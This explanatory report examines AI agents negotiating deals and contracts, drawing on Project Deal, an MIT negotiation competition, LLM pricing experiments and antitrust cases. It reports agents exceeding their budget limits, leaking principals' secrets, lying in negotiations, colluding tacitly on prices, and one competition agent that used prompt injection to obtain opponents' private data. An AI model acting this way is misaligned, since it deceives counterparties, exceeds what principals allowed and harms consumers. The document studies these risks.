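Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested unequal models in a market for real goods. Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices and in what negotiating style, and Anthropic gave each of them a $100 budget. Their agents then traded in the company's chat system for a week without human approval of any deal. Four versions of the market ran in parallel. Claude Opus 4.5 represented everyone in two of them, and in the other two each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Participants later exchanged the goods according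 to the results of one all-Opus market, in which agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

In the mixed markets, people with Opus completed about two more deals on average than people with Haiku. Across all four markets, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. In one case, the same buyer bought the same broken bicycle from the same seller for $65 when Opus was selling and for $38 when Haiku was.

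The participants barely noticed the difference. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that chance could easily produce. They had seen their results from all four markets, but not which model had produced them. A company would usually know even less, because it sees only the deal its agent made.

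Anthropic calls this a pilot with a self-selected group, and colleagues trading ping-pong balls have less reason to bargain hard than companies do. But participants in the mixed markets got their model at random, which is fairly convincing evidence that the model caused the difference in results.

### What instructions can change

Two parties using the same model can still give it different instructions, but asking for a tougher tone may not help much. In Project Deal, people who told their agents to bargain aggressively did not sell more or buy more cheaply. Their items sold for about $6 more, but almost entirely because they had set higher asking prices themselves.

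*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes an MIT competition in which 278 participants from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents. Each agent negotiated with every other agent over each of a rental contract, an employment contract and the price of a chair. The competition produced 180,098 negotiations, including those in a preliminary round. GPT-4.5 rated every prompt for warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy, and for dominance, meaning firmness in pursuing one's own interests.

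Warm agents did better overall, mainly because they reached more deals. When negotiations ended in a deal, dominant agents got more for themselves and warm agents earned fewer points. Suppose a dominant agent wins 60% of the surplus when it makes a deal but reaches a deal in only 70% of negotiations, while a warm one wins 48% and reaches a deal in 95%. The warm agent averages 45.6% of the surplus per negotiation, against 42% for the dominant one. A company that can easily find another supplier loses less when a negotiation fails, so it might still prefer the dominant agent.

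MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes some of the entries. Other agents often walked away from "The Art of the Deal", whose prompt called for ruthless tactics. "Therapist 2.0", told to build rapport and then use what it learned to get as much as it could, did well. Before every negotiation, the overall winner, "NegoMate", worked out its goals, how much each term mattered and when to walk away. Another high-scoring agent used prompt injection to obtain its opponents' private information.

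The competition doesn't prove that warmth caused the better results, because the warm prompts may have been better in other ways too. The overall ranking rewarded agents for leaving the other side satisfied. Each negotiation was also a one-off, whereas a host and its customer have to work together for two years.

Instructions about the substance of a bargain can matter much more than tone. In the negotiations between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, the buyer's share ranged from about 26% to 67% depending on how patient each side was, and changing the model had a far smaller effect. Liang and Xu also tested whether a principal could gain by misstating its patience to its own agent. When the seller's true patience (δ) was 0.7, seven of the nine models earned more on average when told it was 0.9. But the other agent received the same false figure and had no reason to doubt it, whereas a real counterparty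 might.

### When both sides upgrade

The host and the firm may each hope to gain by buying a stronger model. The table shows the buyer's share of the surplus for each pairing of GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 in the experiments, including when both sides use the stronger model.

| | Buyer uses GPT-5-mini | Buyer uses GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller uses GPT-5-mini | 41.9% | 52.3% |
| Seller uses GPT-5.2 | 35.2% | 37.9% |

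Applied to the $48,000 surplus in the hosting deal, these shares give the firm about $20,100 when both sides use the smaller model and $25,100 when only the firm upgrades. If the host upgrades too, the firm gets $18,200, but it would get only $16,900 if it went back to the smaller model. Each side does better with the stronger model whatever the other side uses, even though the buyer is worse off when both have it than when neither does. The stronger pair also captured slightly more of the possible surplus, but not enough to make up for the buyer's smaller share.

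With another pair of models, the effects of upgrading the buyer's and seller's agents might cancel out. In Project Deal, an Opus seller raised the price by $2.68 and an Opus buyer lowered it by $2.45. If those effects are additive, replacing Haiku with Opus on both sides would raise the average price by only 23 cents.

Replacing weak models can benefit both sides. In self-play, the strongest models that Liang and Xu tested accepted no loss-making contracts and captured 98.9% of the possible surplus before accounting for delay, compared with 91.0% for the weakest. Once both agents are competent, a further upgrade seems to affect mainly how the surplus is divided.

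A company can partly override its model's habits by putting the opening price, the limits and the size of each concession in its playbook. It can also run the model against itself with realistic figures to see which role gets more of the surplus. It would have to repeat the test after each update, because the shares in these experiments are specific to particular models, which developers have since replaced. Liang and Xu expect the exact shares to change with new versions, but they expect models to keep differing in how they divide the surplus.

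### What a price leaves out

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers gave each agent a formula or a limit for judging an offer, but an agent that negotiates a contract has to infer the value of a clause from its wording. Both agents can interpret $5,000 a month, but they may not be able to work out what a change to Schedule 4 is worth.

Suppose the host offers to cut the price by $200 a month if the firm accepts the words "gross negligence" in Schedule 4. The firm saves $4,800 over two years. But suppose there is also a 5% chance that ordinary carelessness by the host will cause a $300,000 breach. With the new wording, the firm could claim only $60,000 of that loss, leaving $240,000 uncovered, so the change costs it an average of $12,000 (0.05 × $240,000). The firm ends up $7,200 worse off on average, although the deal would look better for the buyer in a study that compared only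 prices.

If two copies of one model both think the new wording makes no difference, they will not bargain over it, and the firm may give up its protection without getting the discount. The agents in ContractSim wrote whole supply contracts and faced some of this difficulty, but they were trading food with known values and had no liability clauses to interpret.

Written terms can also make bargaining more honest. Zhu and colleagues used AI judges to detect lies in their transcripts and found that agents often lied more when price was the only issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5's lie rate was 23.3% in negotiations with several terms and 50.4% in those about price alone. They suggest that haggling over a price relies on claims that are hard to check, such as a rival quote or a tight budget. The firm's agent can read Schedule 4 but can't verify what the host says about its costs.

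## Can similar models settle on the same terms without an agreement?

If two agents can't work out what a clause is worth, they may both accept whatever wording looks normal. When many agents do this, contracts can become more alike without anyone agreeing to it. Economists and lawyers worry about this kind of tacit convergence mainly when competitors' prices rise together. In contracts, "convergence" can mean several things.

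### What convergence can mean

The simplest possibility is that the agents share a default. The host's agent and the bookkeeping firm's agent have both learned that hosting contracts usually cap liability at twelve months' fees, so one writes that cap and the other accepts it, without either having to think about the other. To test this, a researcher could have each agent draft the clause alone from the same facts and check whether the drafts match more often than two lawyers' drafts would.

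Tacit coordination requires each agent to choose a term because it expects the other to choose it too, perhaps because it believes the other is a copy of the same model. Matching drafts can't prove that the agents are coordinating, since a shared default would also produce them. To test for coordination, a researcher would have to change what an agent believes about its counterpart and see whether its choice changes.

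If most hosts and customers use one of a few models, the models' shared defaults alone could make hosting contracts between unrelated parties more alike, without any coordination. Showing that the models caused this market uniformity would require comparing contracts from before and after companies adopted them, and also looking at companies that didn't, because a new law or court ruling can also make everyone change a clause at once.

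### Focal points

The economist Thomas Schelling explained how people coordinate when they can't communicate. Suppose two people each name a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize only if the numbers match. Only 100 of the 10,000 possible pairs win, yet people often succeed by choosing 1, 50 or 100. Schelling called such choices focal points, and they stand out for reasons unrelated to the size of the prize. In a hosting contract, a liability cap of twelve months' fees might be a focal point. A cap of eleven or thirteen months would work about as well, but neither side would expect the other to propose it.

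Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested more than 20 models, partly on 28 multiple-choice questions that other researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The instructions were to pick any answer, to guess what someone else would choose, or to try to coordinate. The researchers measured agreement as the probability that two randomly chosen players give the same answer:

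Σ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / n(n − 1)

Here n is the number of players and mⱼ is the number who choose option j. If ten agents choose among four liability caps and seven pick twelve months' fees and three pick twenty-four, the index is (42 + 6)/90, or 0.53. Random choices would give about 0.25.

In the main comparison of seven open-weight models with people, the models' answers matched more often than people's when they were told simply to pick. Their lead shrank when the instructions mentioned another player, and people did clearly better on the Nottingham questions. The models' agreement looks more like shared defaults than tacit coordination, because their lead was largest when they weren't asked to think about anyone else. Using models from the same family also raised agreement substantially, by making the answers less varied.

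More reasoning did not help. GPT-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, often wrote a long justification and then chose the first option in a list the researchers had shuffled.

In a real negotiation, the agents can exchange drafts and messages, so they rarely have to guess. Focal points could still affect which terms they propose first and where they stop bargaining.

### Cooperation and the first seat

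Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, had models play matrix games, in which two players each choose one of two actions and a table gives the payoffs. They used four older open-weight models: Llama-3 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 with 32 billion and 72 billion. Each pair played 50 rounds.

One game was the prisoner's dilemma. If both players cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. A player who defects alone gets 5, and the other gets nothing. In any single round, defecting earns more points whatever the other player does. When the models answered without reasoning first, the three larger ones each cooperated with their own copy in every round, while the 8B model almost always defected. The larger models also cooperated fully with each other. But in every pairing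 that included the 8B model, both players defected nearly all the time, because the 8B model's partner responded to defection by defecting.

Cooperation between similar models seems to depend more on the names of the actions than on trust. When the researchers renamed the actions "Circle" and "Square", the larger models' cooperation rate fell from 100% to between 36% and 52%. In six new dilemmas with neutral names, it never exceeded 39%. New names should have made little difference if the models had cooperated because each expected its partner to think alike. The larger models also mostly defected against their own copies in the original game when they had to reason step by step.

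Another game, the battle of the sexes, is closer to a contract negotiation. Both players want to end up in the same place, but one prefers the opera and the other prefers football. In eleven of the twelve pairings of different models, the players mostly or always chose the opera, the first player's favourite. They did so whichever model was the first player, even though the second player's instructions showed that football would give it a higher payoff. But the opera was also the first action listed, and Lekeas and Stamatopoulos acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the listing order from that of the first player's preference. When a model played against itself and reasoned before choosing, the second player began to press for football, and the pairs coordinated less well.

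The party that sends the first draft may have a similar advantage, since its clause is the first option the other side's agent reads. This is only a hypothesis. Nyarko found that law firms rarely added a missing forum clause to the other side's draft, which is consistent with it, but those were human lawyers. The game isn't direct evidence either, because its players made no offers and read no drafts. A researcher could test the idea by having two agents negotiate the same deal twice, with a different side drafting each time, and shuffling the order of the options in their instructions.

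### How similar are the contracts that models write?

Whether a few models would make a whole market's contracts uniform depends on how similarly they draft. The models' predictions in Arbel and Hoffman's hidden-clause test usually agreed, which suggests that models from different developers have learned similar patterns of what a given contract normally provides. But predicting a dispute's outcome leaves much less room for variety than drafting a contract does.

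A better test would give several models the same facts, have each draft the whole contract, and work out from each draft what the firm could claim if a thief copied its backups. Comparing only the wording would not be enough, because clauses with hardly a word in common can have the same effect, and changing one word can greatly alter what a clause does. Repeating the test with different playbooks would show how much of the similarity remains when companies give their agents different instructions.

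### Prices that rise without an agreement

Researchers have studied tacit coordination more closely in pricing software than in contracts. Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that simple learning programs could keep prices above the competitive level without communicating, according to Lee's *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026). The programs punished a price cut with cuts of their own, then returned to the high price. Other researchers have questioned whether some such results show real coordination or only programs that had not tried enough alternatives. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains that the early programs also often needed long training and could be exploited by competitors.

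Language models don't need that training. In 2024 Fish and colleagues put GPT-4 agents in the same kind of market and told them to maximise long-run profit. The agents soon set prices above the competitive level, and apparently harmless changes to the prompt affected how far above it they went.

Lee's own experiment, from October 2026, tested whether this also happens when sellers use different models. Four firms sold similar products that cost 1.00 to make. The competitive price was 1.33 and the price that maximised their joint profit, the monopoly price, was 2.05. Each firm would earn 0.08 per round at the competitive price and 0.20 at the monopoly price. High prices are hard to maintain because a firm that cuts its price to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05 earns 0.34, and its rivals drop to 0.08. Lee measured collusion as

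(π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N)

where π is the average profit, π_N the competitive profit and π_M the monopoly profit. An average profit of 0.17 therefore gives a score of about 75%.

Each firm's agent saw all four prices from the last 20 rounds and could not communicate with the others. Lee used each developer's cheapest model with as little reasoning as possible, and ran every mix of models 20 times, with 200 rounds per run. When all four firms used the same model, Claude scored 79%, Gemini 72% and DeepSeek 24%. GPT did not score above zero, but only because its prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away.

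Mixing the models did not reliably reduce collusion. On average, mixed markets were about as collusive as single-model markets, and only the market with one firm per model did significantly worse than the single-model average. Markets that included Gemini were more collusive than single-model markets of the same models, while markets that included Claude were less collusive. Gemini opened with the highest prices but earned less than Claude and DeepSeek in mixed markets because they priced slightly below it. Once a market had settled, Gemini responded to a new undercut only about one time in five.

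Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), whose work Lee summarises, also found that pairing models from different developers did not reliably prevent collusion. Telling the agents not to collude did not reduce it, but outside enforcement did.

There is also some evidence from real markets. Lee cites research on German petrol stations, where profit margins rose after both stations in a local market adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

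Contract terms are probably harder to coordinate than prices. Lee's agents saw every rival's price and could react in the next round. A host usually can't see which liability caps its competitors accepted in private negotiations, and each contract fixes the terms for a year or two. Hosts can more easily watch the standard forms that competitors publish on their websites, so they seem more likely to coordinate tacitly on those forms than on negotiated changes.

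### Who loses when agents agree?

Sellers who keep prices high together gain at their customers' expense. In Lee's market, if sellers moved from the competitive price to the monopoly price, the share of customers who buy nothing would rise from about 2% to 24%, and the rest would pay more.

A buyer and a seller have to agree to do business, so it isn't suspicious when their agents quickly settle on a liability cap. A bad cap usually hurts one of the two parties, and the self-play experiments on price showed that two copies of one model can consistently favour one role. Contract terms can also hurt outsiders. If both agents accept a clause that keeps data breaches confidential for as long as the law allows, the bookkeeping firm's clients, who had no agent in the negotiation, take longer to find out that someone has their records.

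*Institutional AI* (2026) describes research by Affonso on "vertical tacit collusion", in which online platforms and sellers independently learn strategies that together exploit the biases of shoppers' AI agents. This harms consumers even though the platforms and sellers never made an agreement.

Suppose every host's drafting agent narrows the exception for data breaches to gross negligence. Customers could no longer avoid that change by switching hosts, and in the earlier example it cost the customer $12,000 on average over two years. Customers would be equally badly off whether the hosts had colluded or their models had learned the same default. The remedy would differ, because with a shared default a single host could attract customers by offering the old exception, provided they noticed it. Reviewing agents could help by comparing the liability terms of several hosts, which few small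 firms do now.

### What competition law requires

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat price-fixing between competitors, a horizontal agreement, as illegal without considering its effects. They usually weigh the effects of a vertical agreement, such as one between a manufacturer and a retailer. An ordinary contract between a host and a customer normally raises no antitrust issue. In a "hub-and-spoke" conspiracy, competitors each have a vertical agreement with the same company, the hub, and also a horizontal agreement with each other, which courts call the rim.

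Competitors who merely behave alike do not break this law, even if they watch one another. Without direct evidence of an agreement, a plaintiff needs additional facts, called plus factors. These include a motive to conspire, conduct that would make no sense in a competitive market, and signs of a traditional conspiracy, such as exchanged assurances.

Two federal appeals courts have applied these rules to hotels that used the same pricing software, made by Cendyn. In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, Judge Carlos Bea (2025) upheld the dismissal of a case against Las Vegas hotels. The plaintiffs had not alleged that Cendyn shared one hotel's confidential data with another, and they had dropped their appeal over an alleged agreement between the hotels. Bea reasoned that hotels that independently buy the same advice still have an incentive to undercut each other. He compared the software to a market-research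 firm with several hotels as clients, and warned that forcing competitors to use different suppliers could harm competition. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2026.

The Third Circuit reached a different result for Atlantic City casino hotels in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026). The plaintiffs alleged that Cendyn's software combined the hotels' current, confidential prices and occupancy figures to recommend a rate to each, that the hotels knew this, and that they accepted 90% of the recommendations. They also alleged that the hotels rented 5% fewer rooms in 2022 than in 2019 but charged 25% more for them. A casino hotel earns money from guests who gamble, so it would normally cut its rates to fill empty rooms. The court found a price-fixing agreement plausible and revived the case, but the plaintiffs still have to prove their allegations. Holland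 & Knight (2026), a law firm, says the decision makes such claims easier to bring.

Both decisions concern prices, but they suggest how courts might treat AI models that draft contracts. Hosts that independently use a model trained on public contracts resemble the Las Vegas hotels. The risk would be greater if a vendor used each host's confidential contracts to recommend liability caps to its competitors, and the hosts knew it. A company that buys "market benchmarks" for its agent should therefore ask where the data came from. Bea also left open whether a company restrains trade by giving a third party binding authority over its prices, which may matter for fully autonomous agents.

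### The rental-pricing cases

The largest American dispute over shared pricing software concerns RealPage, whose products recommend rents to landlords. The Justice Department alleged that the software used confidential information from competing landlords and had features that limited rent reductions. The department announced a settlement in November 2025 (Rico, Associated Press, 2025).

The RealPage settlement restricts the data the company can use and how its software is designed, but competing landlords can still use the same product. According to National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*, RealPage may not use competitors' confidential data to calculate rents, and may train its models on confidential data only if it is at least twelve months old. It must also remove or redesign features that limited price cuts or aligned prices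 between competitors. MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) reported court approval in May, but describes the approval as final in the headline and preliminary in the summary.

Renters had also sued RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and managers. A federal court approved nearly $360 million in settlements, according to an October filing described in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026). The settling companies deny wrongdoing, according to the official settlement website (Angeion Group, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*). Because they settled, the court never decided whether they had conspired.

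Other cases continue. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that a group of states wants to pursue its own claims despite the federal settlement. In the District of Columbia, a judge has cancelled the March 2027 trial date, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*. New York has passed a law on algorithmic rent-setting, but a federal court has blocked part of it on constitutional grounds, according to PYMNTS's *Court Ruling Adds Constitutional Wrinkle to Algorithmic Pricing Debate* (2026).

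### When uniform terms help

Uniform terms have advantages beyond the network benefits Kahan and Klausner describe. If every host offers the same liability terms, the bookkeeping firm can choose mainly on price and service. A small firm without a lawyer may also get a better contract from a sensible shared default than from a form its supplier wrote alone.

Uniform wording concentrates risk. Suppose 1,000 hosting contracts each contain a liability clause with a 2% chance that a court will interpret it in a way that costs the customer $100,000. The expected total loss is $2 million, however many versions of the clause exist. If all the contracts use the same wording, there is a 2% chance that every customer loses at once, for a total of $100 million. If there are 50 versions with independent risks, each used in 20 contracts, there is a 64% chance that at least one version fails (1 − 0.98⁵⁰),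 but each failure costs $2 million. An insurer could cover a $2 million loss much more easily than a $100 million one.

A common clause might also be less likely to fail, because more lawyers and courts have examined it. If this scrutiny lowered the risk from 2% to 0.5%, the expected loss would fall to $500,000, although the worst case would still be $100 million. But the pari passu clause in government bonds shows that wide use doesn't guarantee scrutiny.

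Uniformity seems most useful for terms whose main purpose is to prevent confusion, such as how to send a notice or count a deadline. It is riskier for liability caps and exceptions for data breaches, because customers have different needs and the wording determines who bears the loss. A company could let its agent accept the usual notice clause but have it ask how much a data breach would cost before accepting the usual cap.

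## Whose interests does each agent serve when one company supplies both?

The host wants a low liability cap and the bookkeeping firm wants a high one. If both went to the same law firm, its lawyers would need each client's written consent before acting, and in a hard-fought deal they might have to refuse. If both use agents that run on one developer's model, one company again supplies both representatives. But no professional rule requires that company to ask for their consent, and the parties may not know they share a supplier.

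### Why lawyers rarely act for both sides

American states base their rules for lawyers largely on the American Bar Association's model code. Under its *Rule 1.7 Conflict of Interest*, a lawyer has a conflict if acting for one client would be directly adverse to another. A conflict also exists if there is a significant risk that duties to someone else, or the lawyer's own interests, would materially limit the lawyer's work for a client.

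The American Bar Association lets the lawyer act anyway on four conditions. The lawyer must reasonably believe that each client will get competent and diligent representation, the law must not prohibit the arrangement, neither client can be bringing a claim against the other in the same proceeding, and each client must give informed consent, confirmed in writing. Whether consent is enough in a negotiation may depend on how hostile it is likely to be, according to ICSC's *Seminar 11 Count on Consent Materials*, which describes this area of law as unusually unsettled.

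Giving each client a different lawyer from the same firm doesn't normally remove a conflict of interest, because Rule 1.10, which *1-8 Conflicts of Interest* mentions, extends one lawyer's conflict to the rest of the firm.

The rules for lawyers protect loyalty and confidences, which an ethics committee comment from the New Hampshire Courts calls "fundamental". The North Dakota Courts also protect independent judgment, and bar lawyers from using a client's information to that client's disadvantage without consent. The rules also cover the lawyer's own interests, including incentives such as the hope of more work from the richer client.

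### Two sessions and one supplier

A lawyer who acted for both the host and the bookkeeping firm would have to argue against one client whenever they argued for the other. Two sessions of the same model don't have that conflict, because each receives its own instructions and documents, and neither gains anything if the other does well. They are more like two lawyers with identical training than one lawyer with two clients. Their judgments aren't independent of each other, though, since both tend to interpret a clause the same way.

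An agent might still negotiate less hard with a counterpart that it recognises as a copy of itself. In Project Deal, a buyer's agent said that it was Claude and wanted 19 ping-pong balls as a gift to itself, and the seller's agent welcomed the sale to "a fellow Claude". Anthropic doesn't report that this affected the $3 price, but the exchange shows that an agent can learn which model it is dealing with.

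Confidentiality is in one way easier to protect with AI sessions than with a lawyer acting for both sides. The lawyer can't forget the host's lowest acceptable price, but the firm's session never receives it, provided the supplier keeps the two accounts apart. Information could still pass between them through a memory shared between users, a pooled database of customers' redlines or training on their contracts. An agent can also reveal its principal's secrets itself. In Project Deal, one buyer's agent advertised for a bicycle and said it had up to $100 to spend. This may have done little harm because everyone had the same budget, but a company would lose much of its bargaining position if its agent announced its limit.

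The conflict is more serious for the supplier. How it trains the model affects how the model bargains, including whether it favours buyers or sellers. The supplier also has its own financial interests. If the host pays it $400,000 a year and the bookkeeping firm pays $1,000, it has much more to lose from an unhappy host. If it charges by use, it earns more when negotiations drag on, and if it charges for each completed contract, it earns more when agents settle quickly, even on poor terms.

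These incentives don't prove that any supplier favours its larger customers, and one that did would risk losing the smaller ones. But a law firm with such incentives would have to consider whether they limited its work, and tell its clients. Even a willing AI developer would find that difficult. A law firm can search its client list for conflicts, but a developer whose model runs inside other companies' products may not know who the final customers are.

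In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between platforms. He asks whether a person harmed by dealings between agents can reach someone with the authority to remedy the harm. If one platform supplies both agents, it may have that authority, but it would be judging a dispute between two of its customers about its own product.

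### Agents that exceed their instructions

An agent can also fail its principal without favouring the other side. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models buy and sell real products, including electronics, vehicles and property. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. Both agents knew the retail price, and the seller also knew an estimated wholesale cost. The researchers told buyers never to exceed their budget and sellers never to sell below cost. They set five budgets for each product, from 20% above the retail price to 20% below cost, so in some negotiations the right decision was to walk away.

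Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, exceeded its budget in 11.8% of cases and sold below cost in 7.9%. GPT-3.5 did each in about 6% of cases. The stronger models mostly kept to their limits, but o3 went over budget in 2.7% of cases. Buyers went over budget only when the budget was below the retail price, when customers have the least money to spare.

Some buyers with generous budgets paid more than the listed price, often after the seller had asked about their budget. They were instructed not to reveal it unless necessary, but many did so readily, and the sellers raised their prices to match. Buyers with smaller budgets also got larger discounts, by up to nearly nine percentage points. Part of that difference arises because a buyer with little money can complete a purchase only at a low price, unless it exceeds its budget. But the researchers also found that buyers with large budgets tended to accept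 the first offer they could afford.

A principal can avoid some of this by withholding its true limit from the agent, which then can't reveal that figure or spend up to it. The bookkeeping firm, for example, could tell its agent to aim for $4,500 a month and have a separate program reject any price above $6,000.

Weaker agents also got worse deals. Compared with using DeepSeek-R1 on both sides, using a weaker model for the buyer raised the price by 1% to 2%, and using one for the seller lowered it by 7% to 14%. These figures come from only 39 cases with an average price of about $1.4 million, so a few properties account for much of the result. The models are also old. But any such gap benefits a supplier that sells both a cheap and an expensive model, because it gives each side a reason to buy the expensive one.

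An agent can also let its principal down by giving in to the people it deals with. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a modified Claude that ran a small office shop and sold tungsten cubes at a substantial loss after employees, who were its customers, goaded it.

In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices sent agents to trade books for them after a five-minute chat about their tastes. Each person also ranked ten books, and the agent's ranking matched theirs on which of two books came higher 61% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but it also found that the market fell short mainly because agents knew too little about the people they represented. Similarly, in Project Deal, an agent bought someone the same snowboard he already owned. The bookkeeping firm's agent could follow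 every instruction and still give up cover for backups because nobody had told it how much the backups mattered.

### Does the advice depend on the client?

A model might also push harder for some kinds of client than for others. Snell, in *Artificial Incompetence?*, tested this with GPT-4 Turbo and 30 standard clauses from a commercial lease. Snell asked the model to rate how strongly it would advise a tenant to renegotiate each clause, from 0 (accept it) to 100 (renegotiate), and changed only the type of tenant: an individual, a small private company, a large public company or a nonprofit.

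For each clause, Snell averaged the model's five most likely answers, weighted by their probabilities. For example, when the client was an individual, the model had a 79% chance of answering 25 and an 11% chance of answering 50 for the clause that described the premises, and the average was 31.7. The table shows how the other clients' scores differed from the individual's.

| Client | Average difference | Largest increase | Largest decrease |
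|---|---|---|---|
| Small private company | +4.0 | +39.3 | −5.8 |
| Large public company | +3.0 | +22.7 | −8.4 |
| Nonprofit | +3.7 | +29.4 | −5.4 |

Snell concludes that the model plausibly discriminates against individuals. If so, when both sides use the same model, a corporate landlord could get advice to contest a clause while an individual tenant gets advice to accept it.

The evidence is thin, though. Most of the differences were close to zero, and a single clause accounts for between a quarter and a third of the net difference in each row. Snell ran no significance test and used one old model, one contract and one wording of the question. The clauses were fairly neutral, and the model answered only with a number, while a real client would get reasons and suggested wording. The results are somewhat reassuring for the bookkeeping firm, since the small company got slightly firmer advice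 than the large one, but a bookkeeper who worked alone might have more reason to worry. Anyone can repeat the test by giving an agent the same draft twice and changing only the description of the client.

### What Anthropic asked the lawyers

The *Financial Times* reported in October 2026 that Anthropic was asking law firms how lawyers serve a client while keeping the outcome fair. According to 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese account of that report, the information came from two people familiar with the company's thinking, and Anthropic declined to comment.

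The questions included how often an agent should consult its user during a negotiation and how far it should distrust other agents, since Anthropic wanted it to be sceptical but not paranoid. Anthropic was also working on "negotiation norms" for models that deal with each other. It had explored having the user sign a document confirming the agent's task and the rules it must follow, which Colliander compares to a power of attorney.

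Both accounts rely on the same newspaper report, which cites anonymous sources, and they describe questions the company was considering rather than how Claude negotiates now. With a signed mandate, a principal would at least know where its agent's loyalty ends. The mandate would work best if the counterparty could see its rules too, because the bookkeeping firm can rely on the host's agent to be honest only if it knows the agent has to be.

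Colliander reports that Anthropic's researchers compared agents with human intermediaries. An American stockbroker must seek the best available price for a client, and brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. The researchers suggest that AI agents may need similar certification, plus a test of whether the agent has understood its client.

### Should an agent be partisan, honest or fair?

One argument for a partisan agent is that the other side has an agent too. If each looks only for terms that hurt its own principal, together they may find most of the problems. Snell quotes the model code, which expects a lawyer to act "with zeal in advocacy upon the client's behalf". An agent that gives something up to be fair is also spending its principal's money, which the principal may not have agreed to.

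An agent that tries to be fair can also end up rewarding dishonesty, because it doesn't know the other side's real limit. In the hosting deal, the midpoint between the two sides' limits is $5,000 a month. If the firm's agent aims for the midpoint, but the host's agent falsely claims a minimum of $5,000 instead of $4,000, the price rises to $5,500, and the firm pays an extra $12,000 over two years.

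Honesty is a less demanding requirement. The firm's agent can refuse to reveal its limit, but it can't invent one or make up a rival quote. A rule against lying may benefit both sides. If the firm's agent falsely claims it can't pay more than $4,300, and the host's agent falsely claims it can't accept less than $4,800, the deal may collapse and the parties lose the whole $48,000 surplus. The rule also makes direct questions useful. The firm's agent could ask whether any definition narrows Schedule 4, and the host's agent would have to answer truthfully or decline, and declining would be a warning.

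A party whose agent is honest can lose out to one whose agent isn't. A common supplier could help by training both agents to follow the same honesty rule, something two rival law firms can't easily arrange. But parties who want a more ruthless agent can switch to another supplier, so competition may weaken the rule.

Project Swap gives some idea of how much a person loses when their agent also looks out for others. Anthropic had agents swap books for 201 employees, telling half of the agents to be ruthless and half to make sure that everyone got a book they liked. Colliander reports that the ruthless agents did better by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, while upgrading an agent from Haiku to Opus made six times as much difference. According to 凤凰网, some of the cooperative agents deliberately took books their own person had ranked lower. Employees swapping books with colleagues may accept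 that more readily than a company would accept a worse liability clause.

The best argument for requiring more than honesty from agents is that one party's agent may be much weaker than the other's, and Project Deal suggests that people with the weaker agent may not notice. Michelle Vaccaro, who led the MIT negotiation competition, told the *Financial Times* that capable models could give bargaining skill to people who could never afford a representative, but could also widen the gap if the best models go mainly to those with the most resources. Still, honesty seems easier to require than fairness. An agent can check its statements against what its principal told it, but judging whether a price is fair depends partly on facts that only the other side knows.

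### One model that openly serves both

The parties could also use one model as a neutral adviser. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026) tests an "information fiduciary", a third party that receives secrets from both sides and must not use them against the side that revealed them. The design follows a procedure Howard Raiffa proposed in 1985. The parties first reach a deal by themselves. The third party then interviews each of them privately and proposes a new agreement, which replaces the first only if both accept it.

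The timing matters because revealing private information is less risky after the price is fixed. A buyer who urgently needs a web domain hides the deadline during price negotiations, since the seller could use it to hold out for more. Once they have agreed on a price, the buyer can mention the deadline, and the seller can admit to wanting a quick sale too. In an auction experiment that Yang and Nyarko cite, suppliers recommended the buyer's favorite project location 94% of the time when asked after winning, but 42% of the time when asked beforehand.

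In their own experiment in January 2026, American adults negotiated in pairs over the sale of a domain. One played a teacher who had bought it by mistake, and the other a small-business owner. Each earned $3 plus a bonus of up to $3 that depended on how good the whole agreement was for them. The control pairs kept the deals they made. In the other pairs, GPT-4.1 interviewed each person for three minutes. It could see the agreement and the negotiation, but not a person's private instructions unless that person shared them. A second agent then read both interviews and wrote the proposal.

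Both people accepted the proposal in 65 of 75 pairs. In nine pairs only one accepted, and in one pair neither did. People in the pairs with the fiduciary rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 in the control group, and rated the agreement fairer. The proposals left the price unchanged in 73 pairs. They mostly added terms, such as when to pay, how to transfer the domain and what the seller guaranteed. Every proposal contained terms other than price, but only 16% of those pairs' original agreements did.

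Yang and Nyarko take the acceptances as evidence that the proposals left at least one person better off and neither worse off. The experiment can't fully establish that, because it measured people's opinions of the terms rather than the terms' value. The control group had no interview, so some of the extra satisfaction may have come from the attention, or from hearing that the system looks for "win-win" improvements. The negotiations were also short, with little money at stake.

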